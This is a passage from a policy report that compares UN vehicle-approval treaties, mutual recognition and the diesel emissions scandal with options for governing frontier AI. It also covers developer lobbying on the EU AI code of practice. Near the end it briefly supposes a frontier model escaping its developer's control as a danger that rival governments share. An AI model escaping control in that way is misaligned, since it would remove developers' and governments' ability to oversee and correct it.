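Both arguments can be right, since governments may need firms' knowledge and still be misled by it. They therefore need a way to check what firms tell them. A government that doubts a claim about a driver-assistance system can buy the car and test it on a track, much as the JRC did, although the diesel emissions scandal showed that testing is no guarantee. Checking is harder with frontier AI because, before release, a model exists only on computers that its developer controls, so a regulator needs the developer's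 cooperation to examine it. Regulators also have fewer sources for a second opinion. Dozens of carmakers and large suppliers understand braking, and a supplier will sometimes contradict a carmaker, but only a handful of companies have trained a frontier model, and they share an interest in how the rules turn out.

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that incumbents can use technical standards to shut out smaller rivals, by attaching compliance costs that only large firms can afford. This form of capture does not necessarily weaken the rules. Counting how often developers oppose a requirement would miss it, because the largest developers might support an expensive one.

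### How AI developers took part in the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is the closest thing frontier AI has to a WP.29 drafting exercise. It is a voluntary text that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the code had to settle a lot because lawmakers added general-purpose models to the Act late and left the provisions vague. Thirteen independent experts began drafting the code in September 2024, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

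Developers were a small minority of participants, and Google complained to the Commission that the others heavily outweighed them. But *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, found that developers had much better access. They attended dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups, and US companies made up nearly half of the reported guest list. Some 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to insiders, did not receive the minutes. In the larger meetings, these organisations submitted questions beforehand through an app, and officials normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves. The other organisations did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

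Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and many of its sources are anonymous, but its best evidence comes from documents. Google and Microsoft submitted papers asking, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the risks that developers must assess to an optional list, and the third draft made that change. The same draft replaced a duty to carry out "copyright due diligence" on other parties' datasets with a duty to make reasonable efforts to obtain information. As with R171, a matching change after a request does not prove that the request caused it, but here the request and the change are unusually specific.

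The administrative support also resembles AAPC's role in Geneva. The Commission had hired consultants to manage participants and summarise their written comments, and the lead firm, Wavestone, had recently won a partner award from Microsoft. Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups had formally complained about conflicts of interest. A professor of public management whom the investigators consulted said that such ties were not illegal and were not automatically a conflict, but could be a political problem.

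AI developers could refuse to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice, which gave them a form of leverage that carmakers lack, because a carmaker cannot sell an unapproved car in Europe. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that some officials had come to measure the code's success by how many large companies signed, which made refusal a useful threat. Months before the text was final, Meta announced that it would not sign. Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati also say that leading US companies saw the latest version when other participants could not. They point out that the threat was weaker than it looked, since the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign, and the Commission could have adopted a stricter code without them.

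Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) is more favourable. It reports that some participants praised the openness of the process but found its pace and the technical knowledge it required to be barriers, and it concludes that the code could still help global governance. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, industry groups called the final text too restrictive, while civil society groups thought the drafters had deferred too much to companies. Complaints from both sides make it hard to believe that developers simply got their way, though they do not show that the balance was right.

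### Which safeguards would matter most

Reserving the vote for governments is essential, but it gives the least protection when it is the only safeguard, because by then governments must usually accept or reject the whole text. For example, a member of the European Parliament complained that the code excused some developers from a duty in the AI Act to keep information on energy use. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate. Delegates in Geneva have more room to amend a text, but they also do most of their bargaining before the vote.

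Disclosure takes little effort, and WP.29 does it better than the EU did. Anyone can look up who proposed what on R171, whereas a writers' representative working on the EU code had to note down names from her screen to learn who else was taking part. An AI forum should publish who made each proposal, and the minutes of any meeting that only developers attend. If a paper contains dangerous details, the forum could withhold those and still publish who wrote it and what change they proposed. Everyone entitled to comment on a draft should receive it on the same day.

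Publicly paid experts would matter most, because disclosure only helps if someone can tell that a proposal is bad. Governments would need enough of them to run their own tests and write their own drafts, and would have to pay them well enough that at least some don't leave to work for developers. On the industry side, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on lobbying over EU technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. Public money should also pay for some specialists from outside government, so that a safety group can follow the drafting from start to finish.

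R171 also suggests that anyone who asks a forum to relax a requirement should first have to produce evidence of how the existing version has worked, and that public experts should check that evidence before the vote. China and Norway asked for roughly this in January 2026. Under such a rule, GRVA would have had to answer them before it adopted the text.

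## Mutual recognition: one approval accepted in many countries

Under the 1958 Agreement, when one government approves a product as meeting a rule, every other country that applies the rule must accept that approval. This duty is known as mutual recognition, and OICA calls it the cornerstone of the treaty in *The 58 Agreement* (2015). An AI agreement with the same feature could give developers a commercial reason to support common rules, but mutual recognition is also the part of the vehicle system that failed most publicly.

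### From application to approval

Suppose a company has designed a new headlamp. It may seek approval for that type of lamp in only one of the countries that apply the headlamp regulation, but it can choose which one. It sends that country's approval authority drawings and a technical description, and supplies as many lamps as the tests require.

A technical service, a laboratory or inspection body that the authority has designated, then carries out or supervises the tests. The 1958 Agreement allows testing on the manufacturer's own premises, and some regulations let an accredited manufacturer act as its own technical service. The authority must select the lamp variant likely to perform worst, so the manufacturer can't submit only its best. It must also review the factory's production controls at least once every three years.

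A lamp that passes receives an approval number identifying the country, the regulation and its version, so an inspector abroad can trace a faulty lamp to the authority that approved it. Authorities can share the paperwork through a secure UN database. On request, each authority must send the others the information behind a decision and a list of the products it has refused. If approving a product means interpreting the regulation in a significant new way, the authority must first consult the others and give them fourteen days to reply.

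### What other countries must accept

Countries that apply the headlamp regulation cannot require another test or certificate before the approved lamp goes on sale. Treaty members that have chosen not to apply the regulation are not bound by this rule. An authority may still grant approvals under outdated versions of the regulation, but other countries do not normally have to accept them.

A country that applies a UN regulation may keep its own national rules alongside it and admit products that meet either. But it cannot set stricter requirements for products that have a UN approval.

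If a country finds that approved lamps do not match the approved type or do not meet the regulation, it tells the authority that granted the approval, which must have the fault corrected. If the lamps fail a technical requirement, that authority must also inform all the other parties, and any of them may ban the lamps until the manufacturer fixes them. If the fault persists after three months, the authority must suspend or withdraw the approval. It can extend the deadline by up to three months if no country that applies the regulation objects.

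These powers apply only when a product breaks the regulation. A lamp might fully comply and still be dangerous because the drafters overlooked something. The treaty's procedure for faulty products does not cover that case. Under the treaty, countries can respond only slowly, by amending the regulation or by giving a year's notice that they will stop applying it.

The treaty has stricter rules for approving technology that conflicts with an existing regulation. One country may approve such a product provisionally, for its own territory only, if it can show that the product is at least as safe as the regulation requires. Other countries can decide whether to accept the provisional approval. A wider approval needs a four-fifths vote, and a country can still decline to accept it.

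### What one approval saves

An example with invented figures shows why manufacturers care so much about recognition. Suppose testing and approving a headlamp costs €50,000, and the maker wants to sell it in ten countries with identical rules.

| | Ten separate approvals | One approval accepted by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of approval | €500,000 | €50,000 |
| Cost per lamp if the maker sells 100,000 | €5.00 | €0.50 |
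| Cost per lamp if the maker sells 5,000 | €100.00 | €10.00 |

The saving matters most for products that sell in small numbers, and for small countries. Suppose the maker expects to sell 1,000 lamps in an eleventh country, at a profit of €20 each before the cost of approval. The €20,000 it would earn would not cover another €50,000 approval, so buyers there would go without the lamp. If that country accepts the existing approval, the maker can sell the lamp there at a profit.

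Mike Hawes, then head of the British carmakers' association, made a similar argument in evidence for *Brexit*, a 2019 UK Parliament report on transport after Britain's departure from the EU. He said that even if British and EU rules stayed identical, a manufacturer would have to go through two tests and might decide that a low-volume model was not worth selling in Britain.

Governments also have an incentive to join. A country that applies a regulation gives its manufacturers easier access to foreign markets and its buyers a wider choice of products, and both benefits grow with each country that joins. The German carmakers' association (VDA) states the industry's goal as "approved once—accepted everywhere" in *Harmonization of conditions for approval*.

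Recognition also gives firms a strong reason to want common rules, and can make them more willing to accept strict ones. The maker in the example saves €450,000, so it would still save money under a stricter common rule that added less than €4.50 to the cost of each of 100,000 lamps. But a lax common rule would save it more, so recognition doesn't make firms prefer strict rules.

### Choosing a lenient authority

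The system's weak point is that manufacturers can choose where to seek approval. An authority that demands extra testing may lose the customer, and its fees, to a less strict one elsewhere. Most of the benefit of the extra testing would go to people in other countries. If a country buys 5% of the cars it approves, it collects all of the fees but suffers roughly 5% of the harm from a bad decision. Each country that applies the rule therefore depends on the least careful authority a manufacturer can find.

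The EU has long had its own version of this system, in which any member state's approval is valid throughout the Union. The European Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) found that nobody at EU level supervised the national authorities, whose expertise and resources varied widely. In principle, manufacturers could go to whichever authority and technical service read the rules most flexibly and charged the least. There was also no effective way to stop a manufacturer from applying in another country after one had refused it.

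Manufacturers paid the technical services that tested their vehicles, and in some countries the same services also sold them advice on how to obtain approval. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) reports the inquiry's findings that fees made up a significant part of the income of authorities and technical services, and that both carried out only the minimum checks the law required. Most testing took place in the manufacturers' own laboratories, where they could test a new model many times before inviting anyone to witness the final test.

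### The diesel emissions scandal

On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that could detect an official emissions test. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that the software was in 11 million vehicles worldwide.

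No authority in the EU had found it, including those that had approved the cars, though several had reason to look. The European Parliament's committee of inquiry concluded that most member states, and at least Germany, France, Italy and Luxembourg, had evidence that emission controls responded to test-like conditions so that the cars would pass. The Commission's JRC had reported a significant gap between laboratory and road emissions in 2011. When national authorities retested diesel cars after the scandal broke, almost all the recent models exceeded the limits on the road, some of them more than tenfold.

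The response was late and weak. Only the authority that had granted an approval could effectively withdraw it, and none had done so by the time of the inquiry's report. The Court of Auditors found in 2019 that no member state had penalised a manufacturer for breaching type-approval law, although Volkswagen and Audi had paid two German states a total of €1.8 billion on other grounds. In the United States, the Volkswagen group agreed to a civil penalty of $1.45 billion and a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

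Mutual recognition helps to explain why one company's deception could spread across a continent. An authority had little incentive to spend money rechecking a car that another country had approved, and it could not cancel the approval if it found a fault. But recognition was not the only cause. The official test was predictable enough to cheat, and the cars met the American standards in the laboratory too.

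The American system trusts manufacturers more before a car goes on sale, since they run the official emissions tests without a witness. The difference is that the EPA repeats about 15% of those tests and backs its checks on cars after production with strong penalties. This suggests that independent checks after approval, by an agency willing to punish violations, matter more than who watches the first test.

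### How the EU repaired its system

The European commissioner Karmenu Vella said in a debate in April 2017 that "our system was not fit for purpose" (European Parliament, 2017). The main legal response was *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), which replaced the old framework in September 2020.

The new law gave the Commission power to test cars itself, suspend or withdraw approvals, order recalls and fine companies up to €30,000 per vehicle. National authorities must now test cars already on the market, and must keep that work strictly separate from granting approvals. Authorities from two other member states may review how an approval authority supervises its technical services. The law also barred approval authorities from selling consultancy and gave technical services the right and duty to inspect factories unannounced, according to a European Parliament summary.

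These changes address the right problems, but some of the required test numbers are small. Each country must test one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered, with a minimum of five, and at least a fifth of those tests must cover exhaust emissions. The European Court of Auditors calculated that the Netherlands, with about 455,000 registrations in 2016, would have to test eleven vehicles, only three of them for emissions. The JRC planned a larger programme of 40 to 50 models a year. The Commission can fine a company only if no member state has already done so, so a token national fine could block a Commission fine. The peer reviews do not apply where a national accreditation body already assesses the technical services. The auditors were writing before most of the law took effect and did not try to judge whether it would work.

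The EU could repair mutual recognition because it has a central body, the Commission, with legal power over member states. A world forum could copy the tests but not that power. WP.29 has no inspectors and cannot cancel an approval or fine anyone. When countries disagree about how to apply a UN Regulation, they negotiate, and if that fails, the chair of the relevant working party looks for an answer that the authorities can accept.

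The rules on automated driving will make recognition depend even more on trust between authorities. When GRVA reviewed the draft UN Regulation in January 2026, Switzerland's representative asked whether the powers the draft gave to approval authorities would extend to "receiving" authorities, those in countries that must accept another authority's approval. The British representative answered that only the granting authority would have them, according to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs.

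This is consistent with the rest of the treaty and spares manufacturers from answering to dozens of authorities at once. But a receiving authority that doubts a headlamp can buy one and repeat the test, whereas much of the evidence that a driving system is safe is in the manufacturer's records and procedures. The receiving authority can ask the granting authority for the information behind its decision, and can ban a system that breaks the regulation. However, it cannot audit the manufacturer, so a breach will be harder to prove. Two authorities may also judge the same safety case differently.

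### AI models do not stop at a border

The VDA notes that a new car without EU type approval cannot be registered in the European market, so a government can keep it off the road. AI models have no equivalent to registration. Some developers run a model on computers that may be in another country and let people use it over a network, and others publish the weights for anyone to download.

A government has some control over models that run on a developer's own computers. It can order the developer to block local users, and a company with customers and offices in the country would probably comply. That control doesn't extend to weights that people have already copied. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, point out that running an advanced model takes much less computing power than creating one, so many more people can use a copied model than could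 have built it. If an authority later withdrew its approval, nobody could recall the copies, so the three months the vehicle treaty allows for correcting a fault would be far too long.

Refusing a model would also protect a country less than refusing a car does. A car with bad brakes endangers the people around it, so a country that keeps the car out is mostly safe. But someone could use an AI model in one country to design a pathogen, then release the pathogen in another. A country that never approved the model, or never joined the agreement, could suffer the worst of the harm. The vehicle treaty gives a country no role in approvals under a regulation it does not apply, but with frontier AI every country would have a stake in how carefully the approving government did its work.

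The commercial incentive for recognition would also be weaker for AI, at least at first. Recognition appealed to carmakers because they already needed separate approvals in many countries. Most governments do not require approval before a developer releases a model, so recognition would replace few repeated tests until more governments introduced such a requirement.

Even then, the fees would be trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Developers would care more about time and security. If ten governments each tested a model in turn before its release, they could delay it by months, and each government with access to the unreleased weights would give thieves another place to steal them from. A single approval that every government accepted would reduce both problems.

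Developers would have less chance than carmakers to shop around for a lenient authority, because few governments can test a frontier model. Most developers would probably apply at home, to a government that wants its own companies to win. The diesel case suggests that such a government may be reluctant to punish them. The European Commission opened legal proceedings against Germany, Volkswagen's home country, as well as Spain, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom, for not penalising the company over its illegal software.

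### A voluntary version for products with AI inside

Another UNECE working party, WP.6, which deals with regulatory cooperation and standards, has tried to extend something like mutual recognition to AI. UNECE's *Compliance of products with embedded artificial intelligence* (2024) combines a model set of regulatory arrangements with a declaration that government agencies can sign. It covers products and services that contain AI and can receive updates, including generative AI that people use online, but excludes self-driving cars and autonomous weapons.

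Under the arrangement, the checks on a product depend on its risk. A low-risk product needs at most a supplier's declaration, a limited-risk product needs one, and governments should consider an independent third-party assessment for a high-risk product. An agency that adopts the arrangement signals that it will accept third-party assessments of a product's AI that follow these principles. The arrangement also calls for regular independent audits of products already on the market, because an update can change a product after its first assessment. If an agency discovers a critical failure, other countries should receive an international alert.

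The text acknowledges that no standard can describe an AI system well enough for compliance to prove the system safe, and that an assessor cannot look inside such a system. Yet it also calls for audits to use pass-or-fail criteria. Such criteria may work for a record-keeping duty, but it is hard to see how they would settle whether a general-purpose model is safe.

The declaration is a modest precedent for frontier AI. It binds nobody, so signing it is little evidence of what a government would accept if its own companies stood to lose. The first projects UNECE proposed concerned medical devices, electrical appliances and toys. The international alert is the part most worth copying, because a country exposed to a dangerous model needs to hear about it quickly, whether or not that country approved the model.

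### Certifying countries instead of products

Trager and colleagues propose certifying a country's whole system for overseeing AI, rather than individual models or companies. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and check whether each country's laws and regulators met them. National regulators would oversee their own developers, so a country would not have to reveal its frontier companies' secrets to an international inspector. The organisation could also monitor firms for countries that lacked the staff to do it.

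Trade restrictions would give the certificate its force. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The organisation could also make these restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading freely with uncertified countries could lose its own certificate. Governments normally have to act together to enforce international rules, but this condition would make enforcement the default, and they would have to act together to avoid it.

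The model comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines and publishes the results. The US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country falls short of ICAO standards. China and the EU have related policies. An airline can therefore lose access to some of the largest markets because its government supervises airlines poorly, even if its aircraft are in good order.

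This reverses the incentive that damaged vehicle approval. Under mutual recognition, a lenient authority can attract business from abroad, and its approvals remain valid everywhere unless someone proves a fault in a particular product. If a country's authority were lenient under jurisdictional certification, all of that country's firms could lose their foreign markets, so the more careful firms would have a reason to press their government to be stricter.

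The plan has serious difficulties. Customs officers cannot tell whether a company used an uncertified model to write the software in a washing machine or to design its motor. Trade restrictions also work best when the country being restricted has more to lose than the countries restricting it. The United States can bar a small country's airlines with little harm to itself, but few governments could do without American or Chinese AI. If the organisation certified both countries regardless of how they performed, the certificate would mean little in the places where most frontier development happens.

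An audit of institutions might also fail to reveal poor supervision. In 2014 Germany had an emissions law, an approval authority and designated technical services, and an auditor checking for these would probably have passed it. Auditors would need to retest some products that the country had approved and check whether its regulators had ever refused or punished anyone. Trager and colleagues cite the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, as a precedent for part of this because it evaluates whether authorities carry out their rules effectively as well as whether the rules exist.

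The two approaches can be combined. During negotiations on the EU's vehicle reform, Ivo Belet, a member of the European Parliament, proposed letting countries stop recognising approvals from any authority that an audit had found in breach, until it corrected the breach (Parltrack, *71 Amendments of Ivo BELET related to 2016/0014(COD)*). An AI agreement could start from the same condition. Governments would accept one another's approvals only while each approving authority passed regular audits that included retests of models it had cleared. Receiving countries would also need the right to question the developer themselves, which Switzerland asked about in January 2026. The agreement could apply first to models that developers keep on their own computers, because a government that loses confidence in an approval can still have access to those models cut off.

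## How the United States, China and Europe agreed on one text

The United States and China have never joined the 1958 Agreement, so neither has to accept another country's approval of a vehicle. But both voted for the same technical requirements for driverless cars as the European Union and Japan. WP.29 made this possible by setting out what a driving system must do and letting each country decide who checks that it does.

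### One set of requirements in two legal forms

The automated driving rules exist as two instruments with matching technical content. According to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries such as Japan, South Korea and EU members, and GTR No. 26 is for countries outside the 1958 Agreement, including the United States, China and Canada.

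The countries using the GTR regulate vehicles differently. In the United States and Canada, manufacturers certify their own products. China requires government approval before a car goes on sale and does not accept approvals granted abroad. The GTR therefore had to work with different kinds of regulators.

A late correction to one paragraph shows how the drafters reached a common text. On 15 May 2026 a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs proposed replacing "approval authority" with "assessment" in paragraph 6.3.2.2.3 of the draft GTR, and GRVA adopted a revised version of the paper a week later. An approval authority is a type of government office that the United States does not have for cars, while "assessment" leaves open who does the work. A Chinese ministry could do it before a car goes on sale, and an American agency could do it afterwards.

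Manufacturers liked the result. In March 2026 their international association, OICA, told WP.29 that the text bridged the two agreements and their different certification regimes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). A company can design one driving system and assemble one set of evidence for it, even if it has to present that evidence to several governments.

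Matching texts can still diverge, however. Because only the 1998 Agreement requires consensus, the United States or China could block a change to GTR No. 26 even if other countries made the same change to Regulation No. 185. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) describes one precaution, an amendment to the vehicle noise rules that replaces a reference to GTR No. 21 with one to the same paragraph of UN Regulation No. 177 in case those two texts diverge. For automated driving, the informal group has asked for authority to amend both instruments, which should help to keep them consistent but would not change the voting rules.

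### The votes of 24 June 2026

More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement voted on the UN Regulation and approved it unanimously, according to CTV News. Thirteen parties, including the United States, China and Canada, voted for the GTR under the 1998 Agreement.

The unanimous vote is slightly weaker evidence of agreement between rivals than it sounds, because the EU's delegation casts 27 votes. The smaller vote on the GTR is better evidence, because any government present could have blocked it.

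The vote established the GTR immediately, but parties can still object to the UN Regulation. The UN notified them of the draft on 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), and they have six months to object, until the end of January 2027. Unless enough of them do, the regulation will enter into force on the day it is considered adopted.

Governments describe the commitment behind a vote for a GTR differently. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each party "is expected to initiate processes" to incorporate all or part of the text, and must explain in writing if it finds that it can't. Transport Canada, the Canadian transport ministry, told the public that Canada would have to develop national regulations that include all or part of the GTR once WP.29 adopted it. The American reading is closer to the treaty, which leaves governments free not to adopt a GTR they voted for. Even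 under the stricter Canadian reading, a government could copy the requirements for data recording, omit the audits, and still have adopted part of the GTR.

The main pressure on a government to follow through is the duty to report its progress. According to older minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, the secretariat told WP.29 that some parties had failed to send their reports and final notifications, and WP.29 reminded them of the obligation. The reports are now public, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Status of the 1998 Agreement of the global registry* (2025), so anyone can see which governments are slow. That may embarrass a government, but it carries no penalty.

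### What the United States has done with earlier GTRs

The United States has turned several GTRs into law, but seldom quickly. The table shows when WP.29's parties established each GTR and when NHTSA published the corresponding American rule.

| Subject | GTR established | American rule |
|---|---|---|
| Door locks (No. 1) | November 2004 | February 2007 |
| Motorcycle brakes (No. 3) | November 2006 | August 2012 |
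| Electronic stability control (No. 8) | June 2008 | April 2007 |
| Pedestrian protection (No. 9) | November 2008 | Proposal only, September 2024 |
| Hydrogen vehicles (No. 13) | June 2013 | January 2025 |
| Electric vehicle safety (No. 20) | March 2018 | December 2024 |

The process was quickest in the case where the United States wrote its own rule before the GTR. When the GTR came first, the American rule took between just over two years and more than eleven to follow, and NHTSA took almost sixteen years to publish even a proposal on pedestrian protection. Votes in Geneva have therefore not reliably predicted when, or whether, American manufacturers would face a new legal duty.

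GTR No. 26 may never become American law. In January 2026 the American delegate told GRVA that the United States was proud of the work. But before the vote, the law firm Sidley wrote in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the United States "almost certainly will not" transpose it into domestic law. The firm mainly cites federal law, which requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, so that a laboratory can repeat a test and get the same answer. A braking rule can meet that requirement by setting a stopping distance, but GTR No. 26 requires a manufacturer to make a convincing case that its system poses no unreasonable risk, and two competent engineers could disagree about whether it had succeeded.

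Some of the same ideas are still reaching American law by other routes. Venable's *The On-Ramp*, a law firm's newsletter on vehicle policy, reports that California now requires manufacturers to describe their safety case in detail before getting a permit for an automated vehicle. In May 2026 a House of Representatives committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill that would require a safety case for automated trucks and buses. NHTSA is also rewriting its standards on brakes, wipers, lamps and other equipment for vehicles without manual controls, as WP.29 did with its older regulations in June 2026.

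The GTR is not responsible for all of this, since American engineers and officials helped write it and brought their own ideas. Even so, the failure to transpose a GTR is an incomplete measure of its influence. Sidley expects the text to shape what American regulators regard as credible evidence of safety, and expects some manufacturers to follow it voluntarily so they can work the same way across markets. Without transposition, however, nobody can enforce the text against a manufacturer that prefers to do less.

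### China's more detailed standard

China is moving faster. On 25 June 2026, the day after the vote, its industry ministry said it had finished drafting a mandatory national standard for automated driving and submitted it for approval. The standard covers all the core technical content of the GTR and adds to it in several places, according to *联合国自动驾驶全球技术法规正式获批发布 我国牵头制定并同步推进强制性国标* (刘, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily.

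The GTR covers both Level 3 automation, where a person must be ready to take over when prompted, and Level 4, where the car can manage without a person in the conditions for which it was designed. The Chinese standard sets more detailed requirements for each level, and for how manufacturers must train and inform users to prevent misuse.

China's most important addition is a set of standardised test scenarios that every system must face. The GTR lets a manufacturer combine simulation, track tests and road tests to argue that its system is safe. China keeps that approach, and the shared scenarios make it easier to compare manufacturers and harder for a weak one to pass on the strength of a well-written argument. However, engineers may tune a system to the scenarios, much as Volkswagen tuned its engines to a predictable emissions test.

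The additions mean that a foreign carmaker will probably need further evidence in China, in addition to what it prepared for Regulation No. 185. The treaty allows this because a GTR does not stop a country from setting stricter rules.

China's government presents the GTR as partly its own achievement. *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that China led the drafting of the core contents, supplied data from tests and real traffic, and made dozens of technical proposals. The other five governments that led the work could make similar claims. But the secretary of GRVA, François Guichard, also called China's role "significant and constructive" in an interview for Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). China had a practical reason to work hard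 on the text. It was writing its national standard at the same time, and the more of that standard it got into the GTR, the less its manufacturers would have to do differently abroad.

### How much each government gave up

The EU accepted the heaviest obligation. Once Regulation No. 185 enters into force, it will bind the EU under international law, and the EU will have to accept approvals that Japan or the United Kingdom grants under it. The EU has taken on such obligations many times before. The European Commission notes that an earlier law replaced more than 50 EU directives with UN regulations. The Commission recommended voting for the new rules, arguing among other things that they would help European carmakers compete, provide economies of scale and suit the EU's geopolitical aims.

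China made few concessions because it was already going to require most of what the GTR contains, and the United States made even fewer because it can decline the text altogether.

The United States, China and Europe agreed on one text but made different commitments. The text describes how a manufacturer should show that a driving system is safe. This is useful because governments that describe the problem in the same terms can compare their results and learn from one another's accidents. But it does not set a common level of safety, because governments can still differ over what a "competent and careful human driver" would do.

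### A common rule in closed markets

The United States has meanwhile been closing its market to Chinese vehicle software. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule against connected cars with certain links to China or Russia, saying a hostile government could use them to collect data or interfere with them remotely. The ban covers software, including automated driving systems, from model year 2027 and communications hardware from model year 2030. Venable reports that two senators, one from each party, introduced a bill on 29 April 2026 that would write many of these restrictions into law, expand them, and add Iran and North Korea. American and Chinese delegates voted for the same GTR eight weeks later.

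A Chinese driving system could therefore meet every requirement of GTR No. 26 and still be illegal to sell in the United States. The ban exists because American officials are worried about who controls the software, not how well it drives.

The United States and China most likely agreed on a common text because both want to sell to other countries. Private robotaxi fleets in the two countries more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, and the International Energy Agency forecasts between 700,000 and three million robotaxis in 40 to 80 large cities by 2035, according to CTV News. Many of those cities will be in countries that make no driving systems of their own. An American and a Chinese company competing for a contract in one of them both gain if the local regulator already accepts the kind of evidence they have. Sidley similarly says that an internationally approved regulation could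 help manufacturers from both countries enter other markets.

On this view, the text can survive even if trade between two of its supporters is blocked, as long as enough other markets stay open. Europe is the most important of these markets. In October 2024 the EU imposed extra duties of up to 35.3% on electric cars made in China, but a Chinese carmaker that pays them and obtains approval can still sell there. If Europe also banned Chinese driving software on security grounds, Chinese manufacturers would have much less reason to care what Regulation No. 185 requires.

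Political bargains can also weaken common rules by opening markets. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU and the United States said they intended to accept each other's car standards, but left the details to later work. This would reverse the order in which WP.29 works, because each side would accept the other's cars before the two had agreed on common requirements. For example, European law requires tests of how a car's front end would injure a pedestrian. In August 2025 the United States had only proposed such a requirement, almost seventeen years after the GTR. If the EU accepted American standards in full, a manufacturer could sell cars in Europe that had never passed those tests, and would have less reason to support a common rule.

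A country that loses its trade links can relax its own vehicle rules and still keep its seat in WP.29, as Russia did. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western carmakers left and sanctions cut off the supply of many parts. In May the Russian government relaxed its technical requirements, and in June the carmaker AvtoVAZ resumed production of the Lada Granta without airbags or anti-lock brakes. A Russian expert nevertheless continued to chair the driver-assistance group, and Russia voted for GTR No. 26.

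The forum therefore held up better than the application of its rules. Delegates could keep negotiating during a war because the work was technical and did not require their countries to trade with each other. But Russia's membership did not ensure that Russian cars had airbags once the parts stopped arriving. Continued American and Chinese attendance at a frontier AI forum would likewise be weak evidence that developers in either country were following its rules.

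### Could the device work for frontier AI?

A pair of matching instruments would suit frontier AI in one respect. The EU, China and the United States regulate AI in very different ways and are unlikely to adopt one another's systems, but they could still agree on what a developer should test for and record. Each government could then decide whether to require approval, inspect afterwards or rely on the developer's declaration.

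The obstacle is that a text like a GTR needs a domestic regulator that can turn it into law. NHTSA has had the power to set vehicle standards for decades, but *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) found that no federal law or regulation in the United States applied to large language models and agents as such. Unless Congress gave an agency that power, no US regulator could turn an AI text into law, even if the government had voted for it sincerely.

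The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI, but the results have been either general or very narrow. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI but did not issue a joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two governments' most concrete agreement on AI by the end of 2025, but it concerns only one military use and places no duty on companies that develop models.

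The political mood then worsened. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked its predecessor's order on AI and issued one that, as Faveri and colleagues note, aims to sustain and enhance American dominance in the field. In February China signed the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris, but the United States did not. In July the White House published a plan that called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies that govern AI. Three days later China proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. An American delegate to an AI equivalent of GRVA would have very different instructions from those that allowed the informal group on automated driving to have an American and a Chinese co-chair.

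### Why the motives differ

Governments had a reason to agree on car rules because they wanted to export cars. The United States is no worse off if Chinese cars have better brakes, and both countries can gain at the same time.

AI developers also want foreign customers, and many would welcome fewer sets of rules. But governments see frontier models as a source of advantage over rivals. A model that is very good at finding software flaws can help an army or intelligence service break into a rival's computers, and one that speeds up research could give a country an economic lead that others find hard to close. In these areas one side's gain can be the other's loss, and a rule that slowed both equally would still favour whichever was ahead. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China to hold back its progress in AI, but no country has tried to hold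 back its headlamp technology in this way.

American officials supported the GTR despite seeing China as a rival in car technology. Sidley notes that the US Department of Transportation describes its own work on automated driving as part of "a race with China to out-innovate", and the United States has banned Chinese software in cars on security grounds. Rivals can still agree on a common text, at least where it requires little sacrifice and offers the prospect of sales in other countries. The vehicle record has no example of governments accepting a text that restrained something they regarded as a source of power, so it does not show whether they would.

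### A shared interest in avoiding accidents

One reply is that rivals can agree on rules without a shared commercial motive if they fear the same disasters. Neither the United States nor China wants a model to escape its developer's control, or a terrorist group to use one to make a pathogen that spreads across borders. Companies have a similar interest, since a disaster caused by one developer could turn the public and legislators against all of them.

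The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to prevent incidents at sea is a good precedent from the Cold War. They signed it because their warships and aircraft kept manoeuvring dangerously close to one another, and a collision could have started a fight that neither government had chosen. The agreement set practical rules on matters such as keeping clear and signalling intentions. Neither navy gave up any ships or trusted the other's aims.

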